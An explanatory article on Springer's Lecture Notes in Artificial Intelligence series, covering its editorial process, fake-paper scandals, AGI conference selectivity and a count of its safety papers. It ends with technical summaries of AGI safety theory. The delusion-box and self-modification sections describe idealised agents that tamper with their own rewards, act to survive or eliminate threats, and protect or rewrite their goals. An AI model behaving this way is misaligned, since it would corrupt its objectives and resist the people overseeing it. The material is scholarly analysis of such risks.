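# Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence: Springer's Proceedings Series and Its Papers on AI Safety and Machine Ethics

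## What is Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence, and who decides what it prints?

Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence (LNAI) is a series of research books from Springer, now part of Springer Nature. Despite its title, it contains research papers rather than teaching notes, and most volumes collect the papers of one conference or workshop. LNAI is a subseries of Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS), which Springer began in 1973 and which has since reached volume 16,000. The computer science bibliography dblp lists that volume, in *Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS), Volumes 16000-16099*, as the first part of the proceedings of a 2025 cryptology conference.

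LNAI covers subjects from automated reasoning and machine learning to robotics and natural-language processing. It also includes much smaller bodies of work on AI safety and machine ethics. Since 2011 the series has published the proceedings of the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to handle the full range of tasks that humans can, and some early papers on keeping such systems safe appeared in those volumes. Other volumes include work on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions. How much either kind of paper gains from the series' name depends on who selected it, and Springer did not select most of them.

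Springer now dates LNAI's founding to 1988, but an older description, preserved in AZoRobotics' *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to the mid-1980s. The founding editor was Jörg Siekmann, who took up the first German university chair in artificial intelligence in 1983 and later helped found the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), according to DFKI's biographical page *Jörg Siekmann*. The current series editors are Randy Goebel of the University of Alberta, Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI and Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University. LNCS as a whole has four editors of its own.

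### One book, two names

LNAI volumes take their numbers from the LNCS sequence, so the same book is often cited under both series names. For example, Springer catalogues the proceedings of the 2011 AGI conference, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), as LNCS volume 6830 and adds LNAI as its subseries, with no second number. The dblp bibliography lists the book under LNCS 6830, while the conference organisers called it LNAI 6830 in AGI-11's *Announcement* (2011). Both citations are correct, so searching reference lists for "LNAI" won't give a full count of LNAI papers. The number 6830 also doesn't show how many AI volumes came before it.

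### From proposal to volume

To apply for a volume, the organisers of a meeting fill in Springer's *Proceedings Proposal Form*. They give the expected attendance, where participants will come from, submission and acceptance figures for the past two years, the reviewing schedule and the reviewers' names. Anyone starting a new conference series must also explain why, and how it will attract good papers. Springer's editorial board compares the answers with the meeting's website and asks about any discrepancies. The organisers may not mention Springer or the series on that website until Springer confirms that it has accepted the proceedings. Springer warns in *Information for Editors of Springer Computer Science Proceedings* that the evaluation can take three weeks or longer.

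In the March 2026 version of its *Guidelines for Volume Editors of Springer Computer Science Proceedings*, Springer requires each conference to have an international program committee (the researchers who review submissions and choose among them) with expertise in the conference's subject. The topics must be related, and Springer rejects conferences whose scope is extremely broad. Every paper needs at least three reviewers, who must read the whole paper. Springer also wants evidence that the conference is really taking place, with authors presenting their papers and an audience able to discuss them.

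The program committee, not Springer, judges the papers, and its chairs normally make the final selection. The chairs are named on the cover as volume editors, and Springer holds them responsible for the contents, including checks for plagiarism. Chairs and committee members may each author or co-author no more than two papers in the volume, which limits how much of it can be their own work. Springer also asks the chairs to state in the preface how many papers were submitted, how many they accepted and how many reviews each submission received, so the preface is the best place to start when checking how selective an LNAI volume was.

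Once the papers are selected, the chairs send Springer the files ten weeks before the conference if they want the book ready in time. Typesetters prepare the pages, and one author per paper has 72 hours to check for typesetting errors but cannot revise the text. Springer wants at least two thirds of the papers to be full papers, meaning twelve pages or more. Papers under four pages go into the back matter, which is not indexed. Springer then submits the volume to databases such as Scopus, Web of Science, dblp and Google Scholar, where most readers will find the papers.

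Springer keeps a veto throughout the process. It may ask for the review reports, and it may reject a finished volume if the committee accepted papers outside the meeting's scope or if the conference never properly took place. The veto applies only to whole volumes. Normally, the publisher and the series editors choose which meetings to include, while program committees choose the papers. Readers can therefore infer from the LNAI label that a meeting satisfied Springer and that, under the current rules, three people should have read the paper. They can infer very little about how good the paper had to be, since one committee may reject most submissions and another may accept nearly all of them.

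### Why computer scientists publish this way

In many sciences, a conference paper is a preliminary version of a journal article. Computer scientists often treat it as the final publication, partly because it appears quickly. Submissions to AGI-11, the 2011 AGI conference, were due on 1 March, and authors heard the result in late April. Springer dates the book to 19 July, twenty weeks after the deadline and two weeks before the conference opened. The series' stated aim, reproduced in Brown University Library's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science (Springer Book Series)*, is to publish new developments "quickly, informally, and at a high level".

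Opinions differ on whether the third of those survives the first two. *Unfortunately, scientific publishing is not immune to fraud and mistakes* (2014), published by Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, started an argument among the site's readers. Some dismissed conference proceedings as unreviewed and nearly worthless. One reader familiar with computer science answered that its best conferences accept between 10 and 20 per cent of submissions, and that journal papers usually appear two to four years later. The same reader thought that LNCS consisted largely of workshop papers, most of them poor. Anonymous comments are weak evidence for any of these figures, but both opinions can be true. A field can do its best work at conferences while a series that serves hundreds of them prints many mediocre papers.

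According to *Information for Authors of Springer Computer Science Proceedings*, Springer lets authors publish a longer version of a proceedings paper in a journal if at least 30 per cent of the longer version is new and they cite the original and explain what they have added.

LNAI includes proceedings, post-proceedings and edited surveys. Proceedings are published in time for the meeting, so authors finish their papers before hearing the discussion. Post-proceedings come out afterwards, usually with "Revised Selected Papers" in the subtitle, so authors can revise their papers in response to the discussion. For instance, two multi-agent systems meetings held together in France in December 2017 produced a joint post-proceedings volume in 2018. In edited surveys, the editors gather chapters on a theme. These books need not come from a conference, and their chapters may not have competed for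 a place, so a chapter's standing depends largely on the editors' judgement.

### Copyright, cost and access

By default, readers or their libraries pay for access, and neither authors nor organisers pay to publish. Participants can usually read the volume free for four weeks around the time of the meeting. After that, readers without a subscription have to buy access unless someone has paid to make the work open. Organisers can pay to open a whole volume, or authors can pay for a single paper. An older *Information for Authors*, written for a conference with an LNCS volume, listed the price as 570 euros for a fifteen-page paper. Springer's "transformative agreements", under which institutions cover the cost of open access for their researchers, don't include proceedings.

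The legal terms have changed since the first AGI volume in the series. In 2011 Springer-Verlag took the copyright in each paper, though the organisers of AGI-11 encouraged authors to put copies on their own websites. Authors now keep their copyright and sign a licence to publish, but this is a limited concession because the rules on sharing are stricter in one respect. The older instructions let an author post the final manuscript, with the reviewers' corrections, on a personal or employer's website and in non-commercial repositories. The licence for 2026 conferences allows the accepted manuscript on a personal website at once, but in an institutional repository only twelve months after publication. Authors may post the version they first submitted anywhere at any time, so during the first year a reader without a subscription may well find a copy that predates peer review.

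### Nonsense papers and later failures

Several hundred committees select the papers, so a careless one can let bad work into print. In 2005 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that strings random words together into what looks like a computer science paper, to show that some conferences would accept such papers. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, later searched published proceedings for SCIgen's characteristic vocabulary. He found more than 120 such papers in over thirty proceedings from 2008 to 2013, according to *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a *Nature* report reprinted in Scientific American. Springer had published sixteen of them, and the engineering society IEEE had published the rest. Labbé could not download everything the two publishers had issued, so the true number may be higher.

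Springer confirmed that the proceedings in question had been peer reviewed. Either the reviewers had approved meaningless text or the reviewing had not happened as the organisers reported, and Springer's admission checks had not detected the failure.

The publisher first announced that it would remove the papers, but by March 2014 it had changed its mind. *Update on SCIgen-generated papers in conference proceedings* (2014) explains that formal retraction was better because it leaves a notice and the page numbering in place. The count then rose to eighteen. Retraction Watch's *Springer fake paper tally up to 18* lists seventeen of them with their volumes. Two came from LNCS volumes and fifteen from other Springer series, and none carries the LNAI label. A book cited as LNCS can belong to LNAI, but judging by their titles, neither of the two LNCS meetings was about artificial intelligence.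 Judging by titles and editors, ten of the seventeen papers came from only five conferences, two from each, as one would expect if particular committees were at fault.

The authors Springer managed to reach said they had not intended a hoax. They had apparently wanted longer publication lists. Springer promised stricter minimum requirements for new proceedings, closer monitoring of peer review and automatic detection of fake papers. It announced the detector a year later in *Springer and Université Joseph Fourier release SciDetect to discover fake scientific papers* (2015). SciDetect compares a document with a collection of known fakes and flags it if the resemblance passes an adjustable threshold. Springer paid for a doctoral student in Labbé's group to work on the problem, added the program to its own production process and gave it to other publishers for free. Labbé cautioned that software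 could not replace peer review.

SciDetect was a good answer to SCIgen, but some papers have faults that don't show in the wording, and even a careful reviewer could miss them. Springer Nature has since retracted 38 works, including conference papers, that relied on a collection of more than 2,900 photographs of children labelled autistic or not autistic. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that nobody had verified the diagnoses or obtained the guardians' consent.

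Springer Nature opened 124 integrity investigations into its books in 2022, 207 in 2023, 217 in 2024 and 210 in 2025, with another 81 by mid-April 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026). The causes include plagiarism, unverified authorship, editorial misconduct and misuse of AI. The company published about 14,500 books in 2025. These figures cover every subject and kind of book, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for LNAI. Springer Nature now plans to attach public notices of concern to books while it investigates them, and it is reconsidering how it reviews books. Publishers have customarily asked a reviewer to read only the proposal and one chapter. Requiring three reviewers for every paper is much stricter, provided the committee follows the rule.

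Springer Nature has added further checks in response to AI-written text. In 2025 it retracted a machine learning book full of references to works that do not exist. That April it had introduced a program that flags irrelevant references for staff to check by hand, announced in *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025). The same month, *Springer Nature donates its unique AI tool that identifies problematic text* (2025) reported that the company had given its detector of AI-generated nonsense to a body that serves the whole industry. In July, *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025) announced a third program, which detects the odd phrases left by paraphrasing software used to disguise copying, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Submissions containing several such phrases do not proceed.

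Springer expects its volunteer reviewers to look for the same signs. In its *Guidelines for Volume Editors of Springer Computer Science Proceedings*, it gives the examples "profound learning" (for "deep learning") and "irregular timberland" (for "random forest"), and treats invented references as evidence that a machine wrote the paper. Reviewers may not upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, and must declare any use of AI in assessing a paper's claims. Odd phrases are becoming less useful as a clue, since current language models write fluent English. An invented reference is still easy to expose, but only if one of the three reviewers looks it up.

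## How are AGI conference papers chosen, and how many concern safety?

The nonprofit Artificial General Intelligence Society runs the AGI conference. Its chairman is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also heads the AI venture SingularityNET. The society dates its own work to 2006 and the annual conference to 2008 (*The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026). dblp's *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists Goertzel as an editor of the proceedings for ten of the fifteen conferences from 2011 to 2025.

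The AGI conference exists to promote the building of general intelligence. In their preface to the 2011 volume, Schmidhuber and colleagues complained that most AI researchers had abandoned the field's original goal, "thinking machines", for narrow and highly constrained tasks. The AGI conferences were for people who wanted to return to that goal. The AGI Society still calls the series the only major one devoted wholly to creating such systems, and in *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* it also calls the series the "most prestigious" gathering of its kind.

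Three publishers have issued the proceedings. IOS Press published the papers of a 2006 workshop in Washington and of the first full conference, AGI-08, held in Memphis in March 2008. Atlantis Press published the 2009 and 2010 proceedings, and Springer has published every volume since 2011, in LNAI. The conference's best-known safety paper is in the IOS Press volume for AGI-08, not in LNAI. It is Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", on the tendencies that very different AI systems would share whatever their goals.

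### How the committee chooses

For AGI-11, authors could submit full papers of up to ten pages or position statements of up to three. Anonymous reviewers assessed the submissions. The program committee then decided whether each accepted paper would be a talk or a less prominent poster, based partly on its quality and partly on how far it addressed what the organisers called "a topic of core interest to the AGI community".

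The AGI Society's *Call for Papers* for AGI-17, the 2017 conference, welcomed work on all aspects of AGI, with the "key proviso" that each paper should contribute specifically to its development. The chairs evidently interpreted this loosely, since they gave safety its own part of the proceedings. Read literally, the proviso would exclude arguments against building AGI and perhaps much of the work on controlling it.

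The format has changed little since. Recent calls invite regular papers of ten pages and "short technical communications" of four, not counting references. The short form is open to position papers and preliminary results. For AGI-25, the AGI Society also required double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, and warned that it would reject any submission that revealed its authors without reviewing it. The 2026 calls don't mention this requirement, and they give different limits for regular papers. The conference website allowed ten pages, while AGI Society's *AGI-26*, the notice on the submission system, allowed fifteen. The longer limit fits better with Springer's current preference for papers of at least twelve pages.

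The AGI conference offered four prizes in 2025. The Kurzweil Prize for the best AGI paper was worth $1,250, Springer and the AGI Society each offered $1,000 for a best paper, and the OpenCog Foundation offered $250 for the best student paper. The society's *AGI-26 Conference* describes the 2026 Kurzweil Prize as an award for the best AGI idea and the society's own prize as one for measurable progress. None of these prizes is specifically for safety work.

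The AGI-11 program committee had about sixty members, several of them well placed to judge a paper on safety or ethics. They included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before; Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, underlies several of the safety papers; and Wendell Wallach of Yale, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, an early book on machine ethics. The committee list doesn't show who reviewed which paper, so it isn't evidence that Hassabis or Wallach approved any particular one.

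Some committee members also had papers in the book. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the two program chairs, co-wrote six, and Mark Ring, a committee member, co-wrote the first two. Springer now limits each chair or committee member to two papers, which would allow Ring's two but not Schmidhuber's six. Small research communities often have this problem, and it still occurs. Michael Bennett, one of the three editors of the 2025 proceedings, wrote or co-wrote three of the papers in them.

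### How selective is it?

The figures for 2011 come from the preface by Schmidhuber and colleagues. The rest come from Springer's descriptions of the 2016, 2017, 2019, 2024, 2025 and 2026 proceedings.

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-11 | 103 | 54 (28 full, 26 short) | 52% |
| AGI-16 | 67 | 36 (24 full, 2 short, 10 poster) | 54% |
| AGI-17 | 35 | 25 (24 regular, 1 short) | 71% |
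| AGI-19 | 30 | 21 (16 full, 5 poster) | 70% |
| AGI-24 | 55 | 25 | 45% |
| AGI-25 | 179 | 72 | 40% |
| AGI-26 | 167 | 60 | 36% |

The 2011 conference accepted more than half of all submissions, as either full or short papers. The 27 per cent acceptance rate in the volume's preface covers only full papers. The contents list has 27 full papers and 24 short ones, 51 in total, so three of the 54 accepted papers apparently dropped out before printing.

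Selectivity has depended heavily on the number of submissions. In 2017 and 2019 the conference received about 30 papers and accepted seven in ten. With so few submissions, a committee can reject the weakest papers but can't be very selective if it wants to fill a program. Submissions more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and the proceedings grew from one volume to two. The committee accepted a somewhat smaller share of submissions in 2025 but almost three times as many papers. Springer describes all 72 papers from 2025 as "full papers", though at least three are six pages or shorter.

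These acceptance rates are far above the 10 to 20 per cent that a Retraction Watch reader gave for the best computer science conferences. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality, though, because they depend on who submits as well as who judges. Inclusion in an AGI volume shows that reviewers found a paper competent and relevant, but in most years it isn't evidence that the paper beat much competition.

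### Counting the safety papers

The count below is original and based only on titles. A paper counts if its title concerns safety, alignment (making a system's goals match what people want) or the choice of the system's goals. Papers on machine ethics or consciousness count only if their titles also meet that test. Papers that treat motivation as a component of intelligence, such as the two on Goertzel's MetaMo framework in 2025, don't count. The titles come from dblp's *AGI 2011*, its equivalents for 2012 to 2017 and 2019, and the first and second parts of the 2025 proceedings.

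| Year | Papers | Safety titles | Borderline titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 51 | 3 | 2 (self-modification; delusion) |
| 2012 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| 2013 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 30 | 0 | 3 (self-reference; self-modelling; "sustainable people") |
| 2015 | 41 | 2 | 5 (two on self-improvement; verification; two on the logic of agents) |
| 2016 | 36 | 3 | 2 (death and suicide of ideal agents; logical uncertainty) |
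| 2017 | 25 | 1 | 2 (artificial morality; "malevolent cyborgization") |
| 2019 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 72 | 5 | 2 ("beneficial AGI"; value under ignorance) |
| Total | 337 | 18 | 16 |

The three clear cases from 2011 are Mark Waser's paper on "rational universal benevolence", Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI". The organisers had accepted Yudkowsky's paper under a different title, "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", which would also have counted. The two borderline papers, both by Ring and Laurent Orseau, are about agents that may damage or deceive themselves. A count by content would therefore include them, making five for the year.

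Bill Hibbard wrote both 2012 papers, one on avoiding unintended behaviour and one on supporting safe design decisions. The two 2015 papers are "Safe Baby AGI" and a paper on inferring human values. The 2016 papers were about agents that rewrite their own utility functions (the rules they use to score outcomes), wireheading (when an agent tampers with its own reward signal) and containment (keeping a system confined while people test it). The only 2017 paper is about whether a machine would let people switch it off.

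Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester wrote both 2019 papers, one of them with other co-authors. One paper has "AGI Safety" in its title. The other is about "ethical intelligent systems" and counts only because its title also refers to orthogonality, the thesis that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. A stricter reader could leave it out. The five papers from 2025 include Craig Kaplan's "Designing Safe SuperIntelligence", a paper on "contemplative superalignment" and one linking alignment to a hypothesis about emotion. Zhaowei Zhang and colleagues wrote the other two, on incentives in alignment and on testing the values of language models.

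Counting by title misses some safety research. In 2014, 2015 and 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published four papers in these volumes on self-reference, idealised agents, counterfactual reasoning and logical uncertainty. They saw this work as groundwork for agents that people could trust, but most of the papers look like pure logic from their titles alone, so they are in the borderline column. Other readers would classify a few papers differently. For example, "beneficial" in Goertzel's "Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI" may describe either the paper's subject or its author's hopes.

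About 5 per cent of the papers concern safety on the strict count, or about 10 per cent if every borderline case is included. Before 2025 no conference in the table had more than three clear safety papers. The 2025 conference had more, mostly because its proceedings were larger; the share was 6 per cent in 2011 and 7 per cent in 2025. Over those fourteen years AI safety grew from the concern of a few dozen people into a substantial research field, but the AGI volumes show little sign of that growth. The share may have risen temporarily in years the table omits, since it covers only nine of the sixteen conferences published in LNAI. It leaves out AGI-20, for example, whose proceedings the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy co-edited.

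Half of the eighteen papers came from four sources. Hibbard, Aliman and Kester, and Zhang's group each supplied two, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter co-wrote three. Everitt was also a program chair of AGI-17, whose proceedings are the only ones in the table with a section headed "Safety" in dblp's contents list. That section contains three papers, but only the off-switch paper's title qualifies it for the count. Everitt's role may well explain the heading. If so, the attention given to safety in these proceedings has depended less on conference policy than on which researchers happened to take part.

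### Where other safety work went

When AGI-12 met in Oxford in December 2012, the university's Future of Humanity Institute held a companion meeting, AGI-Impacts, on the consequences and risks of general intelligence. Papers from that meeting appeared in 2014 in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller. The contributors included Yampolskiy, as well as Omohundro and Goertzel, who had both already written for the AGI conference. The two safety papers in the AGI-12 volume therefore represent only part of the discussion of safety in Oxford that week. The arrangement also meant that LNAI largely published the work on how to build AGI, while work on its possible effects appeared elsewhere.

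Larger conferences have since invited papers on alignment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that cooperated with the organisers of AGI-17, held its fortieth conference in Singapore in January 2026. It encouraged authors to submit to a Special Track on AI Alignment as well as to the main program. AAAI publishes its own proceedings, so these papers are also not in LNAI.

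The AGI conference has no safety track. The AGI Society's *Call for Papers* for AGI-26 lists eighteen topics, from robotics to the philosophy of AI. The closest to safety is "Broader Implications of AGI", which is vaguer than its 2017 equivalent, "Implications of AGI for Society, Economy and Ecology". The organisers also sought papers for special sessions on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, on predictive coding and active inference (two related theories of how brains learn and act), and on practical "proto-AGI" systems.

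The same organisers give ethics and safety more prominence in their publicity. AGI Society's *The 18th Annual AGI Conference* describes AGI-25 as "first and foremost, a technical research conference", but lists how to guide emerging systems "cognitively and ethically" among its main questions. The society's press release for AGI-26, published through Chainwire as *AGI Society Announces 19th Annual Summit on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2026), named safety and alignment protocols as a key theme, and Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) reported a focus on accountability as systems gain autonomy.

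These statements are evidence of what the organisers want the public and potential speakers to expect, and the talks and panels may have matched them. The call for papers is better evidence of which papers the organisers wanted. It leaves room for safety, because its list of topics is explicitly open-ended, and the same eighteen topics drew five safety papers in 2025. But an author with a new alignment result could submit it to a dedicated track at AAAI, and would have to file it under "broader implications" at the AGI conference.

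## Which AI safety ideas were set out in the AGI volumes?

Most of the safety papers in the AGI volumes that later researchers have built on share a method, which is to start with a mathematical model of an ideal agent, drop one of its unrealistic assumptions and work out how the agent would then behave. The usual starting point is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with no information about its surroundings. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can complete that calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit rather than a design.

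AIXI also stands outside its environment, sending actions and receiving observations and rewards through a channel that nothing can tamper with. But a real machine could interfere with its own sensors or code, and so could other things around it.

### The delusion box

Orseau and Ring won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their two AGI-11 papers. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe how an agent values its options with two equations:

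vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here h is the history so far, with every action and observation in order. Adding an action a gives ha, and adding the resulting observation o gives hao. The agent assigns probability ρ(o | ha) to that observation. The utility function u assigns each history a number, |h| is the history's length, and w(t, |h|) is the weight that an agent deciding at time t puts on utility at step |h|. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by ρ. The value of a history is its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest value. AIXI is the special case in which u(h) is the latest reward and ρ gives more weight to shorter programs.

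Ring and Orseau then add a "delusion box", which stands for any means an agent has of altering its observations before it receives them. Four agents, identical except in what they value, respond as follows:

| Agent | What earns utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal | Writes the shortest observations that meet the goal |
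| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use, because its own inventions teach it nothing |

Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step and the box yields 1. Over ten equally weighted steps, work yields 6 and the box yields 10, so a reward maximiser that is sure the box exists will use it. One that is unsure may use it too. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that it yields the full reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better if P exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71.

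These agents face no threats, so Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agents' code. A reward maximiser that has fixed its reward at 1 can now lose only the code that keeps the box running. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and could make one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

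The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduced the "Simpleton Gambit". The *Simpleton Gambit* entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes it as an offer of a reward larger than the agent could get any other way, on condition that the agent makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts, but if the offer isn't real, it has given up its future choices for very little.

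Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI. This is weak safety advice, because such an agent does what its designers specified but its utility function contains nothing about people. They also presented their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could.

### Learning values instead of rewards

In the same volume, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that the trouble lies in reward itself. A reinforcement learner in the real world pursues expected reward, and people want other things. Dewey proposed a "value learner", an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence. In simplified notation, it picks the action a with the highest value of:

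Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

Here h is a complete possible future, including the past that led to it, and P(h | a) is the probability of that future if the agent takes action a. Each u is a candidate utility function, and P(u | h) is the probability that it is the right one given h. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone should value reaching its owner's home or workplace, depending on where the owner is, so it changes its utility function when it finds out.

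A value learner can resist the delusion box. For example, it might have two candidate utility functions. The first measures work done, and gives 0.6 a step for working and 0 for sitting in the box. The second measures the reward reading, and gives 0.6 for working and 1 for the box. If the evidence gives the first a 90 per cent probability, the expected value is 0.6 a step for working and 0.1 for the box. Over ten steps, a reward maximiser gets 10 from the box, but the value learner expects only 1 from the box and 6 from working, so it chooses to work.

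The result depends on what the designers count as evidence. P(u | h) is conditioned on the future the agent brings about, so the agent may be able to choose a future with convenient evidence. Suppose entering the box produced readings that cut the weight on the first candidate from 90 to 30 per cent. The box would then be worth 0.7 a step, and the value learner would use it too. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when certain agents have this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

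Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper from AGI-12, offered a different answer. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history. It then calculates utility from what the program implies about the world, not from raw observations:

u(h) = Σₛ P(s | h, q) · u₀(h, s)

In this equation, s is one possible sequence of the world's internal states, P(s | h, q) is its probability given the history and the model, and u₀ is the utility of that sequence together with the history. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the calculation accounts for any tampering. In the earlier example, the agent would receive a perfect reward reading, but its history would show that it had switched on the box, so it would infer that the work was still undone. The agent also has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, because better information helps it raise its utility. Hibbard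 noted that this reason disappears in a fully predictable world, because an agent with an accurate model of that world does not need to observe it.

The same paper proposes building a safe AI in two stages. First, an agent that cannot act learns a model of the world, including what each person values, while separate human-level AI systems talk to people on its behalf. A later agent then acts on those values, averaged so that helping the worst-off counts for more. It uses the values people held when it started, which removes any incentive to make people easier to please. The weakness is that the first stage requires safe human-level AI systems, and building those would already solve much of the problem.

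In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed these and other proposals and judged that wireheading remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving systems. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as information about the right utility function, much as Dewey's could. Everitt and Hutter add a constraint on its actions, defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designers don't need to list everything that counts as wireheading.

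### Agents inside their own world

Ring and Orseau's mortal agents still had one unrealistic advantage, an infinitely fast computer outside the world to run their code. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also from AGI-12, removed it. The environment itself now runs the agent and determines how much computing it gets. The value of a sequence of agent states is:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

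The sum runs over every possible next state πₜ, the agent's whole program and memory at time t. The environment produces that state with probability ρ, and γₜ is the weight on utility at that step. Unlike the 2011 equations, this one has no maximum over actions, because whatever the agent "chooses" is already part of what the environment computes. The only free choice is the starting program π₁, which the programmers select subject to a length limit.

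Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best starting block is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, even if the agent has to move away from its original cells.

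An agent in this position has to treat its future self as part of the world and check that this future self will behave well. In their AGI-14 paper *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares showed why this is hard for an agent that relies on proof. Their agent has a safe default, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests alternatives, and the agent accepts one only with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default.

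If the component suggests a successor that works in the same way, the agent can approve it only by assuming that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both use the same proof system. A consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents an agent with a standard, trustworthy proof system from approving even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself.

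Simply giving the agent the missing trust leads to the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

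Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, each successor uses a weaker proof system than the last, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. In the second, each system in an endless series trusts the next about a restricted class of statements, such as a guarantee that the AI never destroys the world. This allows unlimited rewrites, but only for goals that fit the restriction.

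A related difficulty is that AIXI cannot accurately model a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI. In their AGI-15 slides for *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called this a "pretty fundamental flaw". Their remedy is a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent can ask the oracle whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than p.

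The oracle avoids contradiction because it can answer at random when the probability equals p exactly. Otherwise, a program could query it about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite. An answer of "yes" would make the program output 0, and "no" would make it output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the random answer is allowed. An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle can therefore model others as powerful as itself. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all three authors worked, adds that certain agents with such oracles reach a Nash equilibrium when they interact, meaning that none could do better by changing its strategy alone.

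### When would an agent change its own goals?

Omohundro argued at the first AGI conference that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), the longer version of an AGI-16 paper, Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. They assumed that the agent could rewrite itself in any way at any time.

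A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to install a function that returns 1 for everything. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, this yields 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. An "ignorant" agent keeps its current utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) will stay the same. Rewriting itself makes no difference to its calculations, so it may seriously damage itself by accident.

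A "realistic" agent also judges the future by its current utility function, but it predicts what its altered self would do. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. For example, a chess program might discover a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 permanently. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would leave it alone because it predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win.

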